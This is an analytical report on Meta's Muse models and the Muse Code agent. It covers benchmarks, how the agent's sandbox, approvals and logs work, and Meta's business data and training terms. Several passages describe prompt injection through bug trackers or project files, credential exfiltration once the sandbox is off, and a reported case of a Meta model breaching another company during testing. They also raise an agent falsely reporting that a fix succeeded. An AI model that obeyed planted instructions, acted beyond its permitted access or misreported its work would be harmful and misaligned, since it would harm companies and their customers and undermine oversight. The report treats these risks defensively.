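Ember's index score rounds to the same number as Haiku's best, at about a third of the cost. TrustList found the same score and cost for Ember on Artificial Analysis's own site the day after the launch, so Meta isn't the only source for these figures. Before rounding, Haiku led by 36.2 to 35.8, a difference few customers would notice.

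The other tests show the risk of letting a small model work unsupervised. Ember scores far above both rivals on business workflows, but still below 40. On OSWorld it gets 69.5 when partly finished tasks count and 33.8 when they don't. It often does most of a job but fails to complete it, which can leave an employee to find the missing step. All three models also score low on long professional documents. Extracting a date from a contract is much easier than that test, but a company that wants a full legal review should expect many errors from any of them.

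Meta reports a score of 37 for Muse Spark 1.3 on the same index, one point above Ember. Ember is cheaper even at its higher price for long prompts, so Muse Spark is now hard to justify for new work unless it performs clearly better on a company's own tests.

Most of the available comparisons for Wonder come from Meta. *Meta lance Muse Wonder et Muse Wonder Full* (Le Fil IA, 2026), a machine-written French summary, reports that Wonder scored 85.6 on MemoryBench, the highest of the five models Meta compared. MemoryBench tests whether a model recalls details from earlier conversations. On ProgramBench, a programming test, Wonder scored 50.0 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 70.5. A company might therefore choose Wonder for an assistant that follows a client's affairs over months, but it would need a good reason to choose it for writing software.

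Speed depends on both the model and the route. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2* lists Muse models on its gateway, another intermediary, where version 1.1 took about three seconds to start replying and then produced around 150 tokens a second. The 2,500 output tokens for each contract would take about 20 seconds, including the initial wait. LLMBase's *All Models* lists Ember at 336 tokens a second, which would cut the generation time to about seven seconds. Harder work takes much longer. Ember averaged 3.1 minutes per task in the Intelligence Index, which is fine for overnight processing but too slow for a customer waiting on the phone.

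All these comparisons will soon be out of date, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made major model announcements in the same week that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3.

### What Meta's safety tests found

Before releasing a model, Meta tests whether it could help with chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks, and whether it could act on its own in ways people can't easily stop, known as loss of control. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the method. Meta tests each model before and after adding safeguards, to see what they achieve, and monitors its use after release.

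For the original Muse Spark, released in April, Meta reported strong safeguards in every category it measured and concluded that the model could not act on its own well enough to pose a loss-of-control risk. The full safety report was less reassuring about prompt injection, and a company that builds an agent on the API does not have Sentinel to limit the damage from an attack.

The April model is not among the seven on the API. Meta has since trained its models to work longer and with less help, so the conclusion about the April model acting alone may not hold for Muse Spark 1.3 or Wonder. Customers would do better to check the safety results for the exact model they plan to use.

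Meta's approach to safety has been mixed for the later models. It released Muse Spark 1.3 without the maximum reasoning setting, which it delayed until it had finished more safety tests. It gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and published a summary of the results, but released the weights before the full evaluation report. The timing matters more for an open model, because Meta can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

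Meta runs these evaluations itself, and they mainly cover deliberate misuse and extreme risks. They give a company little idea of how often a model will misread a contract or send a refund to the wrong person.

Axios reported in September 2026 that a contractor had given a Meta model internet access during testing, and that the model then breached another company. Axios did not name the model or the company, or describe what the model reached. It is also unclear whether the model chose its target itself or was following instructions for a hacking test that went beyond its intended limits. Wang told Axios that Meta, unlike other leading labs, had not needed to pause any work over safety, but had "meaningfully increased" its investment in safety and alignment.

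API customers, like the contractor, choose what an agent can reach. A company testing a new agent should start with accounts that can't spend money and copies of its records. It should also block the agent's internet access except to the few addresses the test needs.

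## Muse Code: how the coding agent works

Muse Code is a ready-made harness that Meta sells for programming work. Companies that build their own agents on the Muse API have to write the harness themselves. A developer installs Muse Code with one command and runs it in the terminal, inside the project's code folder. Its commands run on the developer's computer, but the model runs on Meta's servers, so the code that the agent reads goes to Meta.

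Meta launched Muse Code on 5 August 2026 together with Muse Spark 1.2. Developers can now also use it with Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder.

### Fixing a bug in a billing system

Suppose the candle shop's billing program overcharges customers who use a discount code. On a $40 order with 10% off, it charges 8% sales tax on $40 instead of $36, so the customer pays 32 cents too much. A programmer describes the fault to Muse Code. The example is invented, but a repair would go roughly like this:

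1. The agent searches the repository, which contains the code and the history of its changes, for the places that calculate tax. It reads those files and the tests that go with them.
2. It writes a plan. If the programmer has asked for one with the command /plan, the agent waits for approval before it changes anything.
3. It adds a test that expects $2.88 in tax, confirms that the test fails, and edits the program to subtract the discount first.
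4. It runs all the tests. The new one passes, but an older one now fails because the edit also made gift cards reduce the tax. A gift card is a way of paying, so it shouldn't. The agent corrects the edit and runs the tests again.
5. It returns the changed lines for review, and the programmer decides whether to accept them.

The older test caught a new mistake. Without it, the agent could have reported success while the program undercharged tax on every gift card order. A reviewer who only checked that the tests passed would have missed the error, though one who knew the tax rules might have noticed it.

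### Subagents, the log and long sessions

If the programmer reports six billing bugs at once, the main agent can give each one to a subagent. Every subagent that edits code gets its own worktree, a separate copy of the project's files that shares the same history, so two subagents can edit the same file without overwriting each other's work. Each saves its changes separately, and the main agent reviews and merges them one at a time, according to *Meta Muse Code review* (Kira, 2026). Kira builds customer service agents at eesel AI and based the review on Meta's documentation and users' comments.

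The number of subagents that can run at once depends on the computer, so in Meta's demonstration with six, four worked while two waited. Worktrees also don't reconcile conflicting changes, so if two subagents change the tax calculation in different ways, someone has to combine the versions and test the result.

Subagents can stay active throughout a session, as 9to5Mac reported at the launch. The main agent can send a follow-up question to a subagent that has already read the billing code, which avoids reading the code again. But that subagent may not know what the others have changed since. Pressing Escape interrupts only the current turn. The programmer has to type /stop to stop the background agents and commands as well.

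Muse Code records each model call, tool call and approval decision in a text file on the developer's computer. After a crash, it can rebuild the conversation from this log and continue. Daniel Vaughan (2026) compared Muse Code with OpenAI's Codex the day after the launch and considered this perhaps Muse Code's strongest advantage, because Codex could not resume automatically.

The log can't show whether the step interrupted by the crash had finished. Muse Code marks the outcome as unknown and tells the agent to check before trying again. An edited file is easy to check. But if the step was a script that refunds overcharged customers, rerunning it without checking could refund them twice. Such a script should keep its own record of who has received a refund.

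Long sessions can outgrow a context window of about a million tokens. The harness then uses compaction, which replaces older parts of the history with a shorter summary. The summary can lose details, such as a remark about gift cards that the programmer made in the first hour. A lasting rule is safer in AGENTS.md, the project's file of standing instructions. A test is safer still, because it fails when the code breaks the rule, even if the agent has forgotten the rule.

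Muse Code also comes with skills, which are reusable instructions for common jobs. IT-Online describes three: /plan writes a plan for approval, /grill looks for weaknesses in it, and /goal keeps the agent working towards a stated objective. Agentpedia advises naming the test command and its expected result in the objective. An objective such as "tests pass" is too vague, since an agent could run only some of the tests.

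Companies can write their own skills and connect outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, which freeCodeCamp covers in its course on Muse Code. An agent connected to a bug tracker could read a customer's complaint directly, along with any instructions an attacker had hidden there.

### Training the model and harness together

Meta trained Muse Spark 1.2 partly inside Muse Code, which it calls co-training. One of its methods was rejection sampling, in which a model attempts tasks many times and only the attempts that pass a check become training material. The attempts include calls to Muse Code's tools, so the model trains with the same tools and formats it will later use. According to gmagazine, Meta also tuned the training for pursuing goals, compaction and working with subagents.

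Muse Spark 1.1 helped make the training data by generating difficult coding tasks and grading possible solutions. This let Meta easily add more exercises, but if the model graded any solutions incorrectly, the newer model may have learned those errors.

Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, took the release as further evidence that a model's most important quality is its ability to make long sequences of tool calls. Small error rates add up in such sequences. If each call independently had a 1% chance of going wrong, a 100-call job would have a 63% chance of at least one error. The agent can recover from many errors, but each recovery takes time and tokens.

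A model that has practised in one harness may do worse in another. Meta said that it had trained Muse Spark 1.2 in several harnesses and that the model still worked well in other coding agents. One Hacker News user quoted by Kira found the opposite in OpenCode, a rival harness, where the model kept searching through files and couldn't finish a simple task. A single complaint is weak evidence, but a company that already uses another harness has reason to test the model there before adopting it. Meta also trained Muse Spark 1.3 in a diverse set of harnesses.

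### Approvals and the sandbox

Muse Code has two protections, both on by default. Approvals control which actions may go ahead. The sandbox uses operating-system restrictions to limit what a command can do once it runs.

By default, an automatic judge reviews actions that would otherwise need the user's permission. A company that wants a person to make those decisions has to switch the judge off. When a command has several parts, Muse Code checks each one. If the user rejects any part, such as one that deletes old invoices, none of the command runs, including harmless parts that come before it.

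The sandbox restricts commands using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands can write only to the project folder and a temporary folder. Even inside the project, they can't alter the folders that hold its Git history and Muse Code's settings. The first connection to each internet destination needs approval. If Muse Code can't confirm that the sandbox is active, it refuses to run the command, though on macOS it checks only at the start of a session.

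The sandbox lets the agent read the rest of the computer's files but not change them. An agent that obeyed a hidden instruction might find a cloud password in another folder, and the approval step for internet access would then be the main barrier to sending it to an attacker. Developers should therefore keep passwords for live systems off any computer where they use Muse Code.

| Protections | What still limits the agent | What the company loses |
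|---|---|---|
| Approvals off, sandbox on | Commands can write only to the project and temporary folders | The chance to stop a bad action before it happens |
| Approvals on, sandbox off | The judge or a person reviews actions that need permission | Limits on what a command can do after approval |
| Both off | Only the limits of the computer and the user's account | Both protections |

When approvals are off, the sandbox still keeps a bad edit to the billing program inside the project, where the programmer can usually undo it. If the sandbox is off, the programmer might approve a routine test run without knowing that one test deletes files elsewhere on the computer. The test could do this because the command runs with all the programmer's permissions.

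The --yolo setting switches off both protections and makes Muse Code trust the project. The agent then follows any instructions in the project's files, even if a stranger wrote them and the developer downloaded them from the internet. Meta warns developers never to use this setting on a computer with access to real credentials or infrastructure.

### Unattended use in build systems

Many companies have a server that builds and tests their software whenever a programmer submits a change, a practice called continuous integration. The command "muse exec" lets this server send Muse Code a written task without a conversation. If a billing test fails overnight, the server could send the agent a task to find the cause and propose a fix by morning.

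Nobody is awake to answer approval requests during an overnight run. E2B, which provides cloud sandboxes for agents, suggests running Muse Code with --yolo inside one of them, so that E2B's sandbox contains any damage instead of Muse Code's own sandbox. E2B's sandboxes can reach the open internet by default, so the company running the agent also has to restrict outgoing connections. It should test with invented customer data, because a real billing database would be as exposed as everything else in the sandbox.

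A company that prefers to keep Muse Code's own sandbox should first check that bubblewrap works on its Linux build server. If it doesn't, every shell command will fail.

In these jobs Muse Code signs in with a Meta API key, which the server supplies as an environment variable, a setting that programs can read. A malicious software package might read the key too, so the company should create a key just for these jobs. Subscription allowances don't cover them. A time limit on each job would stop an agent that keeps retrying the same fix.

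Muse Code can also report its progress as a stream of events that other software can read. *Crate muse_codes* on docs.rs documents a library for this stream. The library's developers worked out the format from output they had captured. The library keeps any event it doesn't recognise, which is a sensible precaution for a company that writes its own monitoring.

The build server should not release the agent's fix by itself. An employee can review it in the morning like any other change.

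### Coding results

Meta's main coding result at launch was 82.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent completes in a terminal. Meta made five attempts at the tasks. According to Agentpedia, Artificial Analysis independently measured 80% for the same model. The gap is between two and three tasks, so the results largely agree.

How much the new model had improved is less clear. *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* (van Weelie, 2026) gives Muse Spark 1.1's score as 76.2%, a gain of 6.7 points for the new model. But Meta ran the old model in mini-swe-agent, a general-purpose harness, and the new one in Muse Code. A harness determines which tools the model has, how much output it sees and whether it can retry after an error. The gain therefore reflects both a better model and a different harness. gmagazine also lists a score of 80.0% for Muse Spark 1.1, which would reduce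 the gain to 2.9 points.

Kira argued that about two-thirds of the improvement disappeared when the harness stayed the same, citing Meta's internal coding test of 440 tasks, where the score rose only from 68.3 to 70.6. But that test has different tasks, and Meta's chart did not name the harness, so the smaller gain could have another cause.

Artificial Analysis's figures, which Tenten collected, offer a better comparison because the firm tests all models in the same way. Between the two versions, Muse Spark's score on the firm's coding index rose 0.9 points, from 71.3 to 72.2, while its score on the index for work with tools rose 9.6 points, from 39.7 to 49.3. Muse Spark 1.2 seems much better than the earlier version at multi-step work but only slightly better at writing code.

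The table combines the August scores with a comparison Meta published in September. DeepSWE tests long programming jobs, and SWEAtlas tests whether a model understands an existing codebase.

| Model and date of Meta's figures | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE v1.1 | SWEAtlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1, August | 76.2 | 53.0 | Not given |
| Muse Spark 1.2, August | 82.9 | 59.3 | Not given |
| Muse Spark 1.2, September | 82.9 | 55.0 | 46.2 |
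| Muse Spark 1.3, September | 88.8 | 75.4 | 59.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, September | 88.8 | 73.0 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5, September | 86.7 | 74.0 | 52.7 |

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* reports the September scores, which put the new model level with or slightly ahead of two leading rivals. Its 20-point gain on DeepSWE is too large to dismiss as noise. But Muse Spark 1.2 scored 4.3 points lower on DeepSWE in September than in August, although the test's version number was the same. A change of harness or settings could explain the drop. Whatever the cause, when one model's score can differ that much between reports, a lead of one or two points between suppliers means little.

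OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have since released newer models. In October, Meta said that it had trained Muse Wonder on varied, long-running tasks and that the model performed at the frontier in coding. Wonder scored well below Claude Opus 5.5 on ProgramBench, which suggests that it still trails on some kinds of programming.

Meta also tested how long Muse Spark 1.2 could keep working by having it improve GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on graphics chips. Runs lasted up to 24 hours and involved more than 1,000 tool calls.

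The study is good evidence that the agent can keep working, but kernels are unusually well suited to this kind of work because a computer can check after every attempt whether the answer is still correct and how much faster the code runs. A billing system has no such score, so the agent could spend a day making the code faster and tidier and still miss the rule that gift cards don't reduce sales tax.

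### What developers found

Early users liked Muse Code's low price but found it unpolished. One developer Kira quotes called it "rough around the edges" but "actually pretty good" with a model that costs almost nothing. Another said it closed immediately after login. These reports date from the first two weeks of the beta, so Meta may have fixed these problems since then.

Kira praised the sandbox, the log and the worktrees most. It said Muse Code was the only agent it compared that automatically creates a worktree for each subagent. Vaughan noted that Codex has also supported parallel work in worktrees for some time, so Meta's advantage there may be convenience.

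Composio, which sells connections between agents and other software, tested Muse Spark 1.2 and a cheap model from DeepSeek on five office workflows across several apps. A task counted as a success only if every record was exactly right at the end, and both models failed all five. In four of them, Muse Spark sent all the required emails but often added wrong rows to the records. It also took 82 minutes, against 55 for DeepSeek, and produced almost four times as much output.

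Composio did not test programming, and it tested an older model. The same kind of error would still be serious in a billing program, where a fix that works for most orders can leave the rest wrongly charged for months.

Kira found no direct comparison of Muse Code with Claude Code or Codex on a real project in roughly 220 comments on the launch. No controlled comparison appears to have followed by early December 2026. A company could run one by taking 20 bugs its programmers have already fixed, giving each agent the code from before the fix, and comparing the results, cost and review time.

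There is little public data on how much Muse Code is used. Amplifying's *Muse Code* counted 568 changes crediting the agent on GitHub, a site where developers share code, as of 12 October. One project accounted for 83 of the 100 changes in a recent sample. In the week ending 22 November, Amplifying found only three new changes. These counts exclude private projects and changes that don't credit the agent, so companies could be using Muse Code far more than the counts suggest.

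### Platforms, plans and limits

Meta has taken Muse Code out of beta, but its developer site still describes Muse Spark on Muse Code and the API as a public preview. The agent runs on macOS and Linux. In August, Verdent found no documented support for running it directly on Windows, though some users had run it through WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows. Companies that use Windows may want to check Meta's current documentation.

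Developers can pay by the token with an API key or choose one of four subscriptions. Amplifying recorded these limits on 12 October 2026:

| Plan | Prompts per five hours | Includes Muse Wonder Full |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday Usage | 10 to 50 | No |
| High Usage | 5 times Everyday | No |
| Power Usage | 20 times Everyday | Yes |
| Maximum Usage | 80 times Everyday | Yes |

Meta shows the prices only during sign-up, and they vary by region. The wide range for Everyday Usage also makes planning difficult, since 10 prompts might last a programmer an hour and 50 could last all afternoon. A subscriber who reaches the limit has to wait or upgrade.

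That stop helps control costs. In August, when Meta charged only by the token, Kira found an email alert but no way to cap spending. One developer entered a credit card, then gave up on Muse Code for fear of an accidental $100 bill. Subagents increase that risk because one request can start several.

By default, subscriptions let Meta train its models on the user's content, so a company should change that setting before anyone opens its code.

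### Controls for a company

Most of the controls that a large company would expect are missing from the available documentation. As of early December 2026, the position appears to be as follows:

| Control | What is documented |
|---|---|
| Single sign-on, which lets staff use their company login | Amplifying lists it as unknown |
| Automatic removal of leavers' accounts | Amplifying lists it as unknown |
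| Central policy for approvals and the sandbox | Settings for each user or run, but no company-wide policy |
| Usage reports | A log on each computer and an event stream for unattended runs, but no company report |
| Spending limit | The allowance in each subscription, but no known cap on API spending |

Meta may privately offer more to large customers. Without a central policy, a company can tell its programmers to keep the sandbox on but can't easily find out who has used --yolo. It could collect the logs from staff computers, but the logs may contain confidential code and would need protection.

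Some early users also complained that login ran through Facebook, which many company networks block. Meta allowed login by email too, but two developers said it asked them for a selfie to verify a new account.

A company can put firmer controls in the systems around Muse Code. It can set its code hosting service to require a second person to approve every change to the billing program, whether a programmer or an agent wrote it. It can also keep the passwords for its live systems on a separate server that neither programmers nor their agents can reach.

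A company that can't send its code to Meta could run Muse Spark Open on its own machines. Meta built that model for coding and agentic tasks. It has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them at a time. But Amplifying lists Meta as the only model provider for Muse Code, so the company may have to use a different harness and test how well the model works there.

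## What Meta says it does with business data

If a company sends code or records to Meta, their protection depends on the terms of the product it uses. Meta's main commitments for Muse are in the launch post, which is addressed to consumers. The Muse API has commercial terms of service, which Meta extended in August to "an artificial intelligence coding harness", evidently Muse Code. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, has the version of 5 August 2026. Meta updated the terms again on 2 October.

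The table is current as of early December 2026. "Not found" means no public document contained the answer. Meta may still have an unpublished document that does, or may give one to large customers.

| | Muse | Meta Business Agent | Muse API | Muse Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does content train Meta's models? | Yes, unless the user opts out | Not found | Standard terms: no. Contributor terms: yes | Standard API key: no. Subscription in Contributor mode: yes |
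| Default setting | Training on | Not found | Depends on the model the customer picks | Subscriptions reportedly start in Contributor mode |
| How to stop training | Change a setting | Not found | Pay for a standard model | Turn off Contributor mode or use a standard API key |
| Use in advertising | Meta promises not to share conversations or virtual machine data with its ad systems | Not found | No specific promise found | No specific promise found |
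| Retention | Fixed period not found | Not found | "As needed", with no fixed period | Same as the API |
| Deletion | Users can tell Muse to forget specific things | Not found | Customers can delete their account, but a deadline for erasing content was not found | Not found |
| Who is responsible for customers' personal data | Not found for business use | WhatsApp has general data-processing terms, but their application to the agent is unclear | The company, with Meta working on its behalf, on standard terms | Same as the API on standard terms |

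### Training on a company's content

Muse users have to opt out if they don't want Meta to train on their interactions. GeekRadar's *Meta's Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026) explains that this choice is separate from what Muse may read and which actions need approval. Limiting Muse to read-only access to email therefore doesn't stop Meta from training on a conversation about that email. Muse has no central controls, so each employee at a company would have to opt out individually.

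Meta's launch post doesn't define "interactions". The word clearly covers the messages a user types, but a Muse conversation can also include figures from QuickBooks or names from a customer list. It is safer for an owner who leaves training on to assume that Meta may use those too.

Meta makes a firmer commitment to API customers. On standard terms, it "will not use Content from Standard Services to train Meta Models", where content means both what the customer sends and what the model returns. Contributor terms, listed as Discounted Services in Meta's legal terms, permit training on all of it. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* describes the Contributor version as a pricing tier with the same weights as the standard model, so the only trade-off for the discount is that Meta may train on the customer's data.

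Meta takes steps to separate Contributor content from the customer's account and API key before training. It can skip those steps when it uses the content for evaluation, quality checks or safety reviews. Customers also have to accept that a trained model may give other people outputs "similar or identical" to their content. For example, if a company sent its pricing formula, a competitor's coding agent might later suggest a very similar one.

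For this reason, Meta forbids businesses to send sensitive, confidential or personal information on Contributor terms, including any code that a contract requires them to keep secret. If the candle shop built a customer service bot on a Contributor model, shoppers would type in their names and addresses whether or not the shop asked for them. Meta offers no way to exclude particular messages from training, so the shop would have to run the whole bot on a standard model. Meta also bars the Contributor option for end users in some places, and each company has to work out where its users are.

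Two features of the API terms could catch out a careful customer:

- **Paying doesn't always prevent training.** In July, Meta promised not to train on content from paid services and reserved training for unpaid ones. The August terms replaced this with the distinction between standard and discounted models, and Contributor customers do pay. An employee who remembers the July rule could choose the wrong model.
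- **Free credit counts as Contributor use** unless Meta states otherwise in the customer's account or the terms. New accounts get $20 of credit, so a company that tests the API with real invoices could be giving Meta permission to train on them, and breaking the ban on confidential information.

The shop could test with invented invoices until the credit runs out. A paid test of 300 real invoices with Muse Spark 1.3 would cost about $4, at about 1.3 cents each.

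Muse Code can fall under either set of terms. If a company uses it with an API key and a standard model, Meta promises not to train on its data. Subscriptions start in Contributor mode, according to Amplifying, which checked them on 12 October. Le Recul's *Muse Wonder : Meta affirme avoir rattrapé OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), a French report based partly on Meta's terms of use, also found that the default lets Meta train on subscribers' code, even on a plan that costs up to $200 a month. No Meta page describing this default was found, so the evidence for it comes from these two reports.

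Turning off Contributor mode protects only future content, according to Amplifying. A programmer who changes the setting after a week may already have sent Meta much of their employer's code. Because the employer has no central way to check the setting, it could ask each programmer for a screenshot.

### What the standard terms still allow

Meta promises not to train "Meta Models" on standard content, but customers instruct it to keep and process that content to detect misuse and to "develop, evaluate, and improve systems for the safety and the security" of its products. Meta might, for example, use a suspicious prompt to improve a filter. The terms define "Meta Models" as models that customers reach through the API, so the promise may not cover separate safety filters that only Meta uses, though Meta doesn't state this explicitly.

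Meta's staff may also read content when checking whether a customer has followed the rules. This is normal for a service that criminals could misuse, but a law firm would need to know about it before sending client documents.

Meta has more freedom with usage data, which includes timestamps, token counts, error logs and the sequence of an agent's tool calls. In July it could use this data to improve the API. The August terms widened that to "other technologies, products and services", subject to the limits on standard services. The sequence of tool calls could show how a company processes its orders, even though usage data doesn't contain the text of an invoice.

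The terms set no fixed retention period for content or usage data. Meta keeps this data for as long as it needs it to run the service, obey the law, investigate possible violations, carry out reviews and exercise its other rights under the terms. A company that has promised customers it will delete their data within 30 days can't use these terms to show that Meta will do the same.

The October update added rules for customers who use Muse models through another company's cloud. According to ConductAtlas, Meta says it neither receives these customers' content nor trains on it. The cloud provider may still give Meta the customer's name, location, billing identifiers and usage volumes. For a company worried about Meta seeing its documents, this could be a better option than the direct API if the cloud provider's own terms are acceptable.

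It is also unclear whether or when Meta erases information that a user tells Muse to forget. Asking Muse to forget a supplier's price, for example, may only stop it from using the price in later conversations. Meta continuously backs up users' data, and no public schedule was found for erasing the original message or the backups.

### The Muse advertising promise

Meta has promised to keep users' conversations and the data on their virtual machines away from its ad systems. Axios reported at the launch that Muse carries no ads. These are different commitments, since an app without ads can still collect information for ads elsewhere.

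The promise is clearest when Muse does work unrelated to Meta. If the candle shop's owner tells Muse the shop is short of cash, Meta has promised not to pass that conversation to the systems that could show her adverts for business loans.

The promise is much harder to apply when Muse works in a Meta ad account. Meta's ad systems already hold the shop's campaigns, budgets, target audiences and results. When Muse reads this data, it copies it to the virtual machine, and the promise can cover only the copy. Meta may still use the originals under its advertising terms.

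Muse can also carry information from a business's private records into Meta's ad systems. Suppose it finds in a shop's Shopify data that customers in Oregon buy the most gift sets, and drafts a campaign aimed at Oregon. The draft has to include the location, budget and advert text, and Muse puts it in Ads Manager, which is part of Meta's ad systems. Those systems then hold a conclusion that Muse drew from the shop's private sales records, even if the owner never activates the campaign.

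Most people wouldn't call this a breach, because the owner asked for the campaign. Meta presumably means that it won't use Muse's data for advertising on its own initiative, but that Muse will send whatever an advertising task requires. Meta does not appear to have publicly confirmed this or specified exactly what the ad connector sends.

A customer list would be more serious because it could contain data about thousands of people who have never used Muse. Meta's ad tools let companies upload customers' email addresses to advertise to those people or to similar ones. It is unclear whether Muse can upload such a list, but if it can, one approval could give the ad systems all of that data. The shop would be responsible for having the right to share it.

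Some information could also reach Meta's ad systems by other routes:

- **Technical data.** The promise names conversations and the machine's contents, but not the technical records that, according to Sheasha, leave the machine. These might show which services a user has connected.
- **Other companies' websites.** Many online shops use Meta's tracking code to report visits and purchases for advertising. If Muse orders packaging from such a site, the seller may report the sale to Meta even though Muse has shared nothing.
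- **Training.** If a user leaves training on, a model may learn from their conversations. Meta does not appear to have ruled out using that model in its advertising tools later. This would be much less direct than showing the owner an advert based on what she wrote.

An owner who wants to choose every detail that goes to Ads Manager can ask Muse to analyse sales and then set up the campaign themselves, which takes a few more minutes.

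### Other Meta services with different rules

The Muse promise does not cover Meta AI, the company's general assistant, which is a separate product. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the adverts they see. It excluded conversations about sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that users could not opt out, according to Ars Technica's *Meta won't allow users to opt out of targeted ads*.

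Meta AI also has tools for analysing Instagram content and ads, so an owner could ask both assistants why a campaign had failed and get similar answers. But Meta's promise to keep the conversation away from its ad systems covers only Muse. A company's written rule for staff should name the app they may use, because "Meta's AI" could mean either.

Meta's Platform Terms list the Commercial Terms and the Business Tools Terms as separate agreements, which cover data that companies send Meta for advertising. They apply when a shop reports its website purchases to Meta, whatever settings its owner has chosen in Muse. The reports continue even if the owner opts out of training in Muse. Removing the tracking code from the shop's website doesn't change what Muse can read.

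### Customer conversations in Meta Business Agent

Meta Business Agent handles information from people who have no agreement about it with the business's AI supplier. The customer who wanted a faint scent for her mother might add that her mother has asthma, which is health information about a third person. The shop can't prevent this because customers can write whatever they like.

TechHelp's *Meta's AI Business Agent is free — your data is the price* argues that businesses give up data under the platform agreement in exchange for the free agent. The warning is reasonable for a free product from an advertising company, but it does not establish that Meta trains models on the chats or uses them to choose adverts. No Meta document was found that settles either question.

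In a 2024 copy, WhatsApp's data-processing terms for businesses apply only where its main business terms make WhatsApp a processor for the business. A processor handles personal data on another organisation's behalf and follows its instructions, while a controller decides why and how to use the data. The copy is two years older than Meta Business Agent, so it can't show whether Meta is a processor or a controller when its own AI reads a message and writes the reply.

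Meta also tells consumers, in a notice called "About Business Chats Using AI from Meta", that a business may use Meta's AI to answer them. This notice doesn't replace a contract with the business. Before turning the agent on, a company should ask Meta in writing whether customer chats train its models, whether they affect the adverts customers see, and how long Meta keeps them. If Meta won't answer, the company could limit the agent to questions about products and opening hours, though customers may still share other information.

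### Documents that legal and security teams look for

A large company usually reviews a supplier's documents before it sends any confidential data. The table shows what such a review would find for Meta's four products.

| Document or commitment | Why a company wants it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data-processing agreement | Limits what the supplier may do with personal data | Standard API terms refer to one. Not found for Muse, and unclear for Meta Business Agent |
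| SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate | An outside auditor has examined the supplier's security | Not found |
| Data location | Some laws and contracts restrict where data may go | Not found |
| Zero retention | The supplier keeps no prompts or answers after it replies | Not found |
| Other outside audits | Someone independent has tested the supplier's promises | Not found for any of the four products |

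The standard API has the best documentation. Meta acts as a processor for it under a separate document the terms call the "MGPT". That document sets out how Meta handles personal data, so a company's lawyers should read it too.

The gap is most problematic for businesses that use Muse. European law requires a written contract when one organisation processes personal data for another. A shop in France that connects its customer records to Muse would need either such a contract or another legal basis for giving Meta the data. Meta launched Muse in Europe as a consumer product, and we found no data processing terms for businesses. A small firm might not notice the problem until a customer asked who had received their data.

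Amplifying lists Muse Code's compliance documents as "not published" and zero retention as unknown. LLM Gateway's *Meta Contributor API*, a reseller's listing, marks SOC 2 as "No" and ISO 27001 as "Unknown" for Contributor models. It also marks them as compliant with the GDPR, Europe's data protection law. That label gives little assurance, because it comes from a reseller and Meta forbids customers to send personal data to those models.

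In September, Meta's developer site linked to terms of service, a privacy policy and a cookie policy, but no certifications page was found there. The API terms refer to a geographic use policy, which governs where customers may use each model, not where Meta stores their data.

Meta made a fuller set of commitments for an earlier service, the Llama API. Its *Llama API Data Commitments* ruled out using customers' content to train models or personalise adverts. Meta also committed to encrypt stored prompts and answers, follow the payment card industry's security standard and maintain a plan for security incidents. These are Meta's own statements, without an auditor's report. They would answer several of the questions that Muse API customers have, but nothing shows that they apply to the Muse API.

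Meta caps its total liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months or $1,000, whichever is greater. A company that spent $156 on processing contracts could recover at most $1,000 for most kinds of loss. The cap doesn't apply to breaches of the confidentiality section, so a customer's lawyer should check whether that section protects the content the customer sends. Meta also excludes liability for lost profits and lost data. In July this exclusion protected both sides, but since August it has protected only Meta and its affiliates.

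Meta promises to cover standard customers if someone sues them because the model's unmodified output infringes a copyright or other intellectual property right. Contributor customers and users of free credit don't get this protection. The protection also excludes claims that arise from combining Meta's service with other software, which is how most companies use an API.

### Why some customers don't trust Meta

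The objection to Meta is about the company's history and business model more than any one clause. Fried (2026), in *Meta's new motto*, described Muse's emphasis on privacy as a major shift for a company built on extensive use of customer data. Meta also has a record of privacy failures, including those that led to its $5 billion penalty in 2019.

Privacy groups have objected to Muse specifically. EPIC, a US research and advocacy group, criticises the scale of Meta's data collection in *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users — but not in a good way* warns that agents may behave unexpectedly after people have given them access to a lot of personal data. The second concern would apply to any supplier's agent.

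Meta may already have lost some business because of distrust. It agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a company that makes AI agents, and some Manus customers reportedly left as a result. No public count of those customers was found. They had already chosen to give an agent access to their work, so they were objecting to the new owner, not to agents in general.

Other customers seem much less worried, judging by how many signed up for Muse or accepted training in return for the Contributor discount. But individuals made most of those decisions. A bank's legal department has to consider the bank's duties to other people and may refuse terms that the bank's employees accept at home.

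Meta mainly answers the general objection by saying that it built Muse to be private from the start, with user controls, the separation from its ad systems and, later, a version of the virtual machine that Meta can't read. Its public promises have some legal force, because US regulators can act against a company that misleads people about how it uses their data. Meta also has a commercial reason to keep them, since proof that it had broken them could drive away the business customers it is trying to win.

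But customers can't verify Meta's promise, because outsiders can't see whether Muse data reaches an ad system. Meta also rewrote the API's training rules within a month of launch, and it can change the terms or features again. A company that builds on the API should keep a dated copy of the terms it accepted and compare each new version with it, particularly the list of models that Meta classes as discounted.
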